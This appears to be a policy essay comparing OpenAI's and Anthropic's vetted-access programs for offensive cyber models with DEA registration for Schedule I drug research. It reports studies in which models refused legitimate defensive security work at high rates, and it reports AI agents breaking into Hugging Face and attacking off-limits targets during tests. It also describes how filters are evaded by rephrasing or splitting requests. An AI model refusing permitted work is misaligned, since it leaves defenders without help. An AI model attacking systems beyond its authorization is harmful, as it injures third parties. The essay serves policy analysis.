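# Licensing Legitimate Users of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Lessons from Controlled-Substance Research Registration

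## Why an AI company would license some of its users

Under credentialed access, an AI company blocks a capability for the general public but unblocks it for users who pass a check on who they are and what they do. OpenAI runs one such program for computer security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic runs another, the Cyber Verification Program. US drug law has worked on a similar principle since 1970. Possessing heroin or LSD is a crime for almost everyone, but a scientist who registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and gets approval may study them. The AI programs date from 2026 in their present form, while the drug system's strengths and drawbacks have had more than half a century to emerge, so the drug system is a natural place to look for evidence on how to run the AI programs.

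### The same words from a tester and a thief

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow, such as revealing a password file or running a stranger's program. Criminals write exploits to break into systems. Exploits are also written by penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems so that they can repair weak points before someone else finds them. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so a tester often needs a working exploit to show that a flaw is dangerous. Writing exploits is therefore a dual-use capability, an ability of an AI model that serves both protective and harmful work.

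*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which is unobjectionable. If the user asks for security vulnerabilities instead, the answer would help an attacker a little and the code's owner a good deal. If the user also asks for an exploit, the model does the main technical work of an attack, though some steps remain. If the user then tells it to find machines on the internet that run the code and use the exploit on them, the model carries out most of the attack itself. The request for an exploit is the hard case because a bank's own tester and a thief who has stolen the bank's code could make it in exactly the same words.

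AI companies screen such requests partly by training the model to refuse and partly with classifiers, automated filters that judge a request or an answer and block it if it falls in a restricted category. These filters have only the text to judge by, and Linder and colleagues hold that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request. They tested two prompts that both asked the model to use a set of cloud credentials to find files with passwords or keys in their names, download them, and clear the activity logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. The prompts differed only in the preamble, so a thief can learn to leave out the incriminating sentence.

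Filters also refuse requests that the rules allow, an error called a false block. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened to people whose good faith was not in doubt. Its 2,390 prompts came from a US collegiate competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 30.5% of those containing a word like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Requests to harden a system, meaning to close off ways into it, had the highest refusal rate of any task type, at 43.8%.

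The models refused even more often when a prompt stated an authorization, for example that the student belonged to the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts, against 11.6% of the rest. Part of that gap could reflect the kind of task on which students felt a need to explain themselves, but when the researchers removed the statements and tried the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often pose as security researchers. That is a bad outcome for the students, but it is hard to say how the models should have responded to the claim alone, since anyone can type it. A claim of authorization becomes useful only when somebody checks it outside the conversation.

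These percentages describe models from 2024 and count vague answers as well as refusals, so they are weak evidence of how often today's filters block legitimate work. The problem persists, though, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page last updated in October, still warns approved professionals that they may be blocked on work their approval covers.

### What the blocked capability can do now

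How much this matters depends on what a model can do with its filters off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the network was small and weakly defended.

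AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a much harder target. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no weak path built in for a model to find. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division, which would give them control of its Windows machines. They received no help beyond that objective.

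*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The cyber range used for the test had taken five months to design, build and secure.

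*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that made the job easier than a real break-in. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching it, one of the Windows defenses was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organizations rely on. The lack of staff is probably the biggest difference from a real break-in, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed by people who are looking. However, AISI expects that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The results are still significant, because AISI concluded that they support rating both Astra models' cyber capability "Critical" on OpenAI's scale.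 A model meets that rating if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

For licensing, the most important test condition is that AISI disabled the cyber safeguards. Members of the public do not get this version of the model, so the result is better read as a rough measure of what the safeguards block. That makes it an upper limit on what a criminal could gain by talking their way into a credentialed access program or taking over an approved user's account, since these programs lift only some of the blocks. It also indicates how much an honest tester could gain from being let in.

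Attackers are already using AI without that access. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software originally written for red teams, the groups that play the enemy in authorized security exercises, and run it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agency adds that the weaknesses under attack are all familiar and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The current attacks therefore do not seem to depend on the strongest capabilities that companies restrict. They do show dual use in practice, because attackers are using defenders' tools against the organizations those tools were meant to protect.

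### Refuse everyone, serve everyone, or check who is asking

A company could refuse every request for an exploit. This policy is cheap to run and requires no judgment about anyone's character. But defenders lose the help, while an attacker can turn to an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it without the developer's checks. Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals can favor the attacker. How much they do depends on the gap between the blocked model and the best one an attacker can download. A refusal deprives both sides of valuable help when the gap is wide, but hurts almost only the defender when it is narrow.

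The opposite policy is to serve everyone, with no false blocks and no paperwork. Most people who ask for security help presumably have honest reasons, but their share of users is the wrong way to judge the policy. Linder and colleagues point out that a model's defensive benefit builds up across many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. One bad user in ten thousand may be too many when a successful intrusion costs $168 in computing.

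It is tempting to look for a better filter instead. Linder and colleagues propose one that ignores what users say about their purpose and scores the technical content of the request:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

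This kind of filter should get the easy cases right more often, allowing the code review and blocking the request to attack strangers' machines. It cannot do much about an exploit request that scores high on both harm and defensive benefit, because a legitimate user and an attacker would send the same text and get the same score. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against around thirty organizations. They describe their own framework as necessary but not sufficient.

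The remaining option is to check who is asking. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out this scheme before the large companies adopted it. A company would filter requests for exploits and similar work for most users and let only authorized researchers make them. This requires a classifier that sorts requests accurately and resists attempts to trick it, and a system that identifies trusted researchers and monitors how they use their access. In February 2026, OpenAI gave much the same reasoning for its pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI wrote that a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the start of a repair or of a break-in, and that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for people working in good faith.

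Checking the person provides information that the text lacks, such as a legal name, an employer, a record of past work, and someone to hold responsible. Most users never need a check. Anthropic tells customers that its ordinary models will review code and patch known flaws without any approval, and that the program is for people whose work gets blocked, such as those who validate exploits or run authorized penetration tests. But a check does not prove good intent, and a verified tester can turn dishonest or lose control of an account. Checks also have drawbacks that the two simpler policies avoid, since people have to apply, someone has to review the applications, and some people with good reasons for access will fail or never apply. Whether checks work better than those policies depends on how much misuse gets past the checks and how large these drawbacks are, and AI companies have had less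 than a year to find out.

### The precedent in drug law

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 had two competing aims: to make drugs available for authorized medical, scientific and industrial work, and to keep them out of the illegal market. The law sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use, potential for abuse and safety, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* explained in 2018. Schedule I, the strictest, holds drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision. The law allows their use only in federally approved research. Schedules II to V cover drugs that doctors may prescribe, in descending order of danger. Schedule II includes oxycodone and morphine.

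The act then requires everyone who makes, distributes, dispenses or studies a controlled drug to register with the DEA, apart from a few exempt groups such as federal officers acting in the course of their duties. More than 1.73 million people and institutions, called registrants, held registrations in 2018. Registrants may pass drugs only along authorized channels, and they must keep records of what they receive and hand on. This creates a "closed system" in which some registrant has to account for a drug from the moment a manufacturer makes it until a patient receives it or someone destroys it. Patients do not register. A Schedule I drug has no patient at the end of the chain, so the last holder is typically a laboratory, and its scientists must go through their own registration process before the drug arrives.

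### What to measure

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item from a lawful holder to an unlawful use or user. The holder may allow it through carelessness or do it on purpose. The Congressional Research Service cites distributors who sell blindly to rogue pharmacies and doctors who write prescriptions with no medical purpose. In an AI program, diversion means the misuse or leakage of credentialed access, as when an approved tester attacks a company that never hired them or a thief takes over the tester's account. An AI company needs to track diversion separately from AI-assisted attacks in general, because those attacks could rise steeply due to open-weight models while the program leaked nothing, or fall while it leaked badly.

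Compliance burden is the time, money and staff that an applicant or approved user spends to meet the rules. Drug registrants have to keep inventory records ready for inspection for at least two years and lock up their stock. Practitioners also have to report a theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it. Many registrants need a separate registration for each place where they work. An AI company asks for other things, such as identity documents and proof of past security work, but the burden also falls on the people the program is supposed to help. A large firm can give the job to a compliance officer, while a volunteer who maintains free software in the evenings has to do it alone.

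The third quantity is the chilling effect, which is the lawful work that people do not attempt because of the rules, including work by people who never apply. It is the hardest to observe. A company can count the applications it rejects and ask approved users how many hours they spent on forms, but it has no record of a researcher who reads the requirements and picks another project.

These quantities should be measured together because a stricter check tends to push them in opposite directions. Each new requirement may keep out a few more thieves, but it will also take honest users some hours and discourage some of them from applying. A company that tracked only diversion would count every added requirement as an improvement, even if nobody applied as a result.

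## How a scientist gets permission to study a Schedule I drug

Suppose a pharmacologist at a state university wants to test how well naloxone, the standard antidote for opioid overdoses, works against one of the fentanyl-related substances. These are chemical variants of fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. She plans to give mice the variant, then naloxone, and measure their breathing. Fentanyl itself is in Schedule II because doctors use it, but the variant is in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use. The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 opened a shorter route for research funded by certain federal departments and for drugs already in authorized human testing (BrainFutures, *The HALT Fentanyl Act*, 2026). Her study doesn't qualify because a private foundation is paying for it and the variant isn't in authorized human testing, so she has to follow the ordinary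 procedure.

### Permission from the state and the university

According to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a scientist must get permission from her state and her institution before she can start the federal part of the process. State requirements vary. She may have to register with the health department, hold a license from her profession's licensing board, and let state officials inspect her laboratory. California also has a panel that reviews research projects in which scientists administer Schedule I or II drugs, according to the California Attorney General's *Expedited Review*.

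An animal care committee at the university has to approve the experiment. If she were giving the drug to people, an institutional review board would have to approve it instead. She would also need an active investigational new drug application, which is how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes testing an unapproved drug on people.

State and federal application steps can conflict. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024), a guide for new research programs, draws on the experience of working researchers and former FDA and DEA employees. It reports that the DEA wants to see the state license before it approves anyone, while the Massachusetts application for a state license asks for a DEA registration number. The guide advises researchers in this position to talk to both agencies.

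### The application

With those approvals in hand, the pharmacologist fills in DEA Form 225 online. She has to complete and sign it herself unless she has filed a power of attorney. The main attachment is her research protocol, whose contents are set by regulation. The government's online code, in eCFR's *Research protocols*, lists what she must provide:

- her name, address, institution, résumé and publications
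- the purpose of the project
- the drug she wants and how much of it
- the number and species of animals, the dose, how she will give it, and how long the project will last
- the place where she will do the work
- how she will store and dispense the drug so that nobody diverts it
- proof of the approvals she already has

DEA's *Researcher's Manual* (2022) adds that she must justify the amount of the drug she requests and give her supplier's registration number. The amount is probably the easiest item for a reviewer to check against the rest of her application. If she plans to give 200 25-gram mice a single dose of one milligram per kilogram, the experiment uses 5 milligrams. She would need a very strong justification to request 5 grams, which is 1,000 times as much.

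DEA staff then check that the application is complete. DEA officials told GAO that 70% of the registration applications they received in 2019 were initially missing something, such as the source of the drug or proof of state and institutional approval. The agency asks the applicant for the missing material rather than rejecting the application outright.

### Review by two agencies

The DEA has 7 days to forward the completed application to the FDA, which judges whether the research has merit and whether the applicant is competent to do it. The FDA then has 21 days if the study involves animals or laboratory work and 30 days if it involves people.

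A small FDA office, the Controlled Substance Staff, reviews the protocols that the DEA refers, following the FDA's *Procedures for Review of Protocols Referred by DEA That Use Schedule I* (2020). Its reviewers look at the source and quantity of the drug, the applicant's affiliation and qualifications, the purpose of the study and the merit of the protocol. For a human study, they also confirm that another part of the FDA has found it safe to proceed and that the applicant is one of the investigators named in the paperwork. They then send a recommendation to the DEA, which makes the final decision.

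These time limits are less strict than they seem. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances*, an applicant whose case runs late is entitled to a written notice of the delay, but the notice doesn't help them get the drug. For fentanyl-related substances, GAO found a median of 56 days from complete application to result.

Before deciding, the DEA checks the backgrounds of the pharmacologist and everyone else who will handle the drug. It also sends a diversion investigator from its local office to see where she will keep the drug, who can get to it and how she will account for it. Barnett and colleagues warn that investigators differ considerably in how they interpret the requirements. They also note that local investigators cannot open the documents an applicant has uploaded to the DEA's system, so most ask her to email some of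 those documents.

Storage requirements can depend heavily on the investigator. According to the DEA manual, researchers should use a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet". Barnett and colleagues say this standard is for doctors and other licensed health professionals, and that animal researchers without such a license face more complicated rules. The pharmacologist has no medical license, so she would be wise to ask her investigator about storage before buying a safe.

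The DEA can refuse to register a scientist if she falsified the application, has a felony conviction involving controlled drugs, has lost her state authorization or is barred from Medicare or a state health care program. It can also refuse if registering her would be against the public interest. To decide that, it weighs the state licensing board's recommendation, her experience with controlled drugs, her convictions, her compliance with drug laws and any other conduct that may threaten public health. If the refusal rests on the FDA's view of her work, health officials have to supply testimony and documents at a hearing, according to the regulation on FindLaw. This lets her challenge their reasoning if she thinks they misjudged her protocol.

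### Keeping the registration

Once registered, the pharmacologist orders the variant on an official form that only she or someone with her power of attorney may sign. She takes an inventory at the start, even if she has no stock, and again at least every two years. She records what she receives, uses and destroys, and keeps the Schedule I inventory separate from her other records. She must report any theft or significant loss in writing to the local DEA office, even if she has already told the university.

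Two years is a long time between counts of a drug measured in milligrams, so Barnett and colleagues recommend counting at least monthly. Some institutions require daily counts with a witness. Researchers also log every time someone opens the drug storage. The DEA's investigator may arrive unannounced to check all this, and at least one such visit took place during a volunteer's psychedelic session.

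A registration normally lasts a year. To renew it, the pharmacologist signs a statement that her protocol, her drugs and the amounts have not changed. If any of these has changed, what she must do depends on the change.

The process is simpler if she only needs more of the same drug. Under the regulation on eCFR, she sends the DEA a request and can buy the extra amount once she has proof that the agency received it. She may not use the extra amount in the experiment until the FDA approves. This lets her place an order without waiting for approval, but it leaves unapproved stock in her cabinet.

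If she wants to add a new drug or do work that goes beyond the original plan, she has to submit a supplemental protocol, which the agencies process like a first application. DEA officials told GAO that researchers typically go through several modifications as the amounts they use change. Fentanyl researchers also need modifications because new variants keep appearing. The officials said that a protocol written for the whole class of fentanyl-related substances could avoid some of this repetition.

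The manual says researchers may go ahead with a supplemental protocol once the DEA notifies them of its approval. In Barnett and colleagues' experience, the agency usually does not reply. Cautious scientists then have to chase their local investigator for confirmation, and others may go ahead without it.

### Why fentanyl is easier to study than its variants

Getting permission would have been much easier if the pharmacologist had chosen fentanyl itself. She would still have to register, lock up the drug and keep records. But a researcher who works with Schedules II to V does not submit a protocol or report which drugs she intends to study, and the FDA does not review her application. The DEA may inspect her laboratory and ask for more documents if it sees a need. To compare fentanyl with the variant, she would need two registrations, because the DEA registers Schedule I research separately.

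Schedule I differs from Schedule II mainly in that its drugs have no accepted medical use, so the extra review does not reflect a higher risk of abuse. NIDA's *The Overdose Crisis*, testimony to Congress in 2021 by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, pointed out that the law describes both schedules as having the same "high potential for abuse", and that Schedule II includes methamphetamine, cocaine and fentanyl. NIDA also cited mirfentanil, which fits the chemical definition of a fentanyl-related substance but which researchers have found to have a low potential for abuse. A scientist would need an FDA review to study mirfentanil but not to study fentanyl.

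It is reasonable to look harder at research on a drug with no medical use, because research is almost the only lawful reason to want the drug and someone should check that the research is real. NIDA objected that other people have often checked already, since grant reviewers, ethics committees and the FDA's own drug reviewers may all have read the same plan. It supported a proposal by the White House drug policy office and the health and justice departments to drop the extra review for studies that had been through federal funding or drug review. NIDA expected no effect on diversion, because the rules on security and inventory would stay in place.

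That was a forecast, and NIDA funds much of the research that would benefit, but the reasoning seems sound for the studies it covered. The reasoning is weaker for the imagined pharmacologist. She has private funding and studies mice, so the FDA's review may be the only time a government scientist reads her plan.

### What the process checks

The procedure combines four distinct checks: who the applicant is, whether she can do the work, what she wants the drug for, and whether she can keep it secure.

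| Check | Evidence | Who judges it in Schedule I | Difference in Schedule II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, employer, state authorization, background check | State and DEA | Little |
| Competence | Résumé and publications | FDA | No FDA review |
| Purpose | Protocol and justified quantity | University committee and FDA | No protocol goes to the DEA or FDA |
| Physical security | Storage plan and site visit | DEA's local investigator | The DEA may skip the visit |

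Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that an applicant would pass the others. A respected chemist may store drugs carelessly, for example, and someone who plans to steal them may have a secure safe. The competence check has the least bearing on honesty, since a skilled chemist who turned to crime would be more dangerous than a clumsy one. It mainly protects against wasted drugs and pointless experiments.

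A statement of purpose is easy to fake, but the protocol ties it to an amount. Somebody who invents a mouse study to get the variant can credibly ask for only a few milligrams, which limits what they gain by lying, although even that much of a drug this potent may be dangerous. Physical security protects against burglars and unauthorized colleagues, but much less against the registrant, who has the key. If she is honest when she applies but decides to misuse the drug a year later, the DEA has to rely on the inventory, the records and the threat of a visit.

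### 28 applications and no refusals

The system is small. DEA officials told GAO that 819 registrants had approval for Schedule I research on July 16, 2020. Two years earlier, DEA had 1.73 million registrants of all kinds, or about 2,100 for each of those 819. The count is more than six years old and predates the HALT Fentanyl Act, so it indicates the system's general scale rather than its current size.

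From February 2018 to January 2020, the DEA received 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances and approved every one. This is limited evidence that the review is a formality, because the DEA had already vetted most of the applicants. Only 9 wanted a new Schedule I registration, while the other 19 were asking to modify one they already had. The agency also knew some applicants well, since 6 of the 27 whose registrations were active in mid-2020 were doing pharmacology under DEA contracts.

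A sample of nine is too small to show how strict the agency is with newcomers. If it refused one newcomer in ten at random, it would still approve nine in a row about 39% of the time.

Even a much longer run of approvals could have several explanations. The applicants may have been suitable. They had all obtained state and institutional approval before the DEA considered them, and some unsuitable applicants may have dropped out at those earlier stages and so would not appear in the DEA's figures. The DEA also helps people complete a deficient application instead of rejecting it.

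It is also possible that the two agencies would approve almost anyone who finished the paperwork. The approval record cannot rule this out, because nobody knows whether any of the 28 should have failed.

Alternatively, unsuitable people might not apply. A trafficker has little reason to give the DEA a name and address and agree to inspections when he can get drugs illegally without doing so. Someone with a drug felony can read the grounds for refusal and decide not to apply. If so, the check deters unsuitable people without having to refuse them. It may also deter suitable scientists, though the DEA and research organizations disagree about how often that happens.

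## How AI companies admit security researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic check an applicant's identity, competence, purpose and security, which are roughly the same things the DEA checks. How closely they check depends on the access tier, which sets the permitted uses, entry requirements and limits. At Anthropic's lowest tier, a freelance bug hunter with a passport can expect a decision in about two days. At its highest tier, the US government takes part in the review and Anthropic sets no target date for a decision. Both companies rewrote their rules during 2026 as their models got better at attacking computers.

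### OpenAI starts with an identity check

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer restrictions. The check used a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to give a whole team access, and researchers who needed still fewer restrictions could apply to an invitation-only tier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

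An identity check gives OpenAI a name and makes it harder for banned users to return, but it doesn't show that someone works in security. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced additional tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also do binary reverse engineering, working out what a finished program does without its source code. OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government agencies that applied to TAC went through the same vetting as businesses.

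OpenAI wanted to automate approvals over time using clear, objective criteria, arguing that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This principle suits a program that mainly checks a passport photo, but it is harder to follow when the company must judge whether a particular firm should have a model that writes exploits on request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which announced the next round of models, gave examples of what each level of access changed. One example was a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With TAC, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

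When then asked to run the exploit against a live web address, GPT-5.5 with TAC declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built a tool to attack the address and checked that it worked by breaking into a test server. OpenAI had therefore drawn the line between writing an exploit and using it on a running system. The model can't tell who owns the address, so with GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI relies heavily on choosing the right customers.

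### Why OpenAI needed a separate model

In August, OpenAI reorganized TAC into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main model at the time. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for security work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often versions of GPT-5.6 completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, which turns the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests.

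OpenAI chose hard requests for this test, so Blue may still be useful for the malware analysis and incident response it is meant for. But the result shows that a company can't admit penetration testers just by switching off a classifier. It may have to train a second model, and one attempt may not be enough. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous version, completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

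### What OpenAI's tiers unlock now

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Blue access on its own does not loosen the safeguards on Astra or on the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models that followed. OpenAI set out these rules in late November:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
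|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
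| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

In August, OpenAI said that both tiers were open to approved individuals. A few may still hold Red as exceptions, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. An independent researcher who wants help from GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gets the same filters as the public, however good her record. To avoid them, she would have to join an organization with Red approval.

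Even for Blue, an applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify her identity and protect her account with a physical security key, a small device she connects when she signs in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and the usual email recovery for these accounts, so someone who loses every key may lose the account. These rules make it harder for a thief to take over a legitimate user's account, though they can't identify bad applicants. For a program like this, preventing account theft may matter just as much as screening applicants.

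An organization's application has to come from an administrator. OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities, the work it plans and the account it will use. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI doesn't name any certificate or track record that would be enough, so a small testing firm can't easily tell in advance whether it qualifies for Red. A large security vendor could much more easily argue that it strengthens the ecosystem. These criteria are less clear and objective than the ones OpenAI promised in April.

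GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest entry rules. OpenAI released it on November 5 to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). By default, customers can connect their own software to the model only from networks that OpenAI has approved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks and to set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

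OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that the researcher has authorized. It did so because AI agents in its test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that surrounds a difficult target with easy ones that are off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and never did so when it also had safety instructions. The training addresses a risk that vetting users cannot, because an honest tester's model may still break into the wrong machine.

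### Anthropic goes from one level to three

Anthropic began with two programs. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, a model not released to the public. The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) loosened the filters on the ordinary Opus and Sonnet models and gave all approved users the same level of access. After six months, on October 6, the company replaced this arrangement with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members move to the highest tier and don't need new approval for current models.

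Every Anthropic tier now includes Mythos, and the tier determines what a user may do with it. An independent researcher can therefore get looser filters on Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work, while OpenAI keeps its standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone outside an organization with Red approval. Neither company lets individuals apply for its penetration-testing tier.

These are the conditions that Anthropic had in place at the start of December:

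| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming suspected flaws | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
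| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Photo ID, a description of the work and, for organizations, registration details | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Identity and a description of the work, authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
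| Security conditions | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, API keys replaced at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, control of outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

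An API key is a password that lets a program use the model without a person signing in, so a stolen key can give a thief the same access. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. From December 15, Defense users will also need phishing-resistant sign-in and can no longer use long-lived keys.

Every administrator of the organization's account counts toward the user limit of 75 or 25, even one who never runs a test. If a company that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back under. The company may add people without reapplying, but only from the team it named in its original application.

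Operating critical infrastructure does not alone qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most power companies and banks to need only Defense Access, because most of their security staff protect systems rather than attack them. Specialized Access, the highest tier, is for teams that test things like flight systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

### What a testing team has to prove

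Anthropic is much more specific than OpenAI about the evidence it accepts for penetration testing. An established testing firm needs only one item from a short list, in its own name:

- a listing as an organization that may assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent CVE credit, meaning public recognition for finding a flaw
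- a recognized testing accreditation

A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been a registered business for at least a year, describes its testing services publicly and employs at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a recent work contract, test report or client reference, in which confidential parts can be blacked out.

A company's in-house red team has to prove that the company takes security seriously, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team names its leader, gives its approximate size, and shows its skill through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A government red team provides much the same evidence, but doesn't need to prove that it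 has a security program.

A CVE credit is probably the weakest item on these lists. It was once good evidence of skill, but Riley reports that an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker rated high severity. As models like this spread, a credit will be weaker evidence of its holder's skill. A good model is less help in meeting the rule that a smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, although a patient criminal could register a company and wait.

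Anthropic also relies largely on organizations to attest that they meet its security conditions, whereas the DEA sends an investigator to inspect the safe. Anthropic can enforce some conditions through software by keeping a workspace in its developer console inactive until settings such as the rules on API keys are correct. It can't check this way whether a company ran background checks on its testers.

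In October, Anthropic aimed to answer everyone within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that their information supported. Applicants now choose a tier, and if they ask for too high a tier, they get any lower one they qualify for while the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Applicants for the Specialized tier must explain which tasks they can't do in the Red Team tier, and this requirement is the closest either company comes to the DEA's research protocol. The other CVP tiers require a general description of the team's work, not a plan for each project.

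### Work for clients

By default, CVP approval covers only internal use, which means work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug hunting as internal if the researcher follows the rules of the company that offers the reward and isn't working for a client. Work for customers is external use and requires a second application for each service or product, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

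This rule matters a great deal to a penetration testing firm, because nearly all of its work is for clients. The firm first has to get into a CVP tier and then usually applies to offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude and review the results. Clients receive the finished report but never prompt the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its unedited answers, a category that was still closed in October. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. That caution makes sense, because such products would give the capability to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

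OpenAI draws the boundary slightly differently. A Daybreak user may test a system that someone else owns if the owner has explicitly authorized it, but may not give clients access or build Daybreak into a customer-facing service. Companies that want to do either must join a separate partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM and the testing firm NCC Group, according to OpenAI. Axios reports in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that these partners may use the models in security products and managed services.

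### What stays banned, and who else reviews

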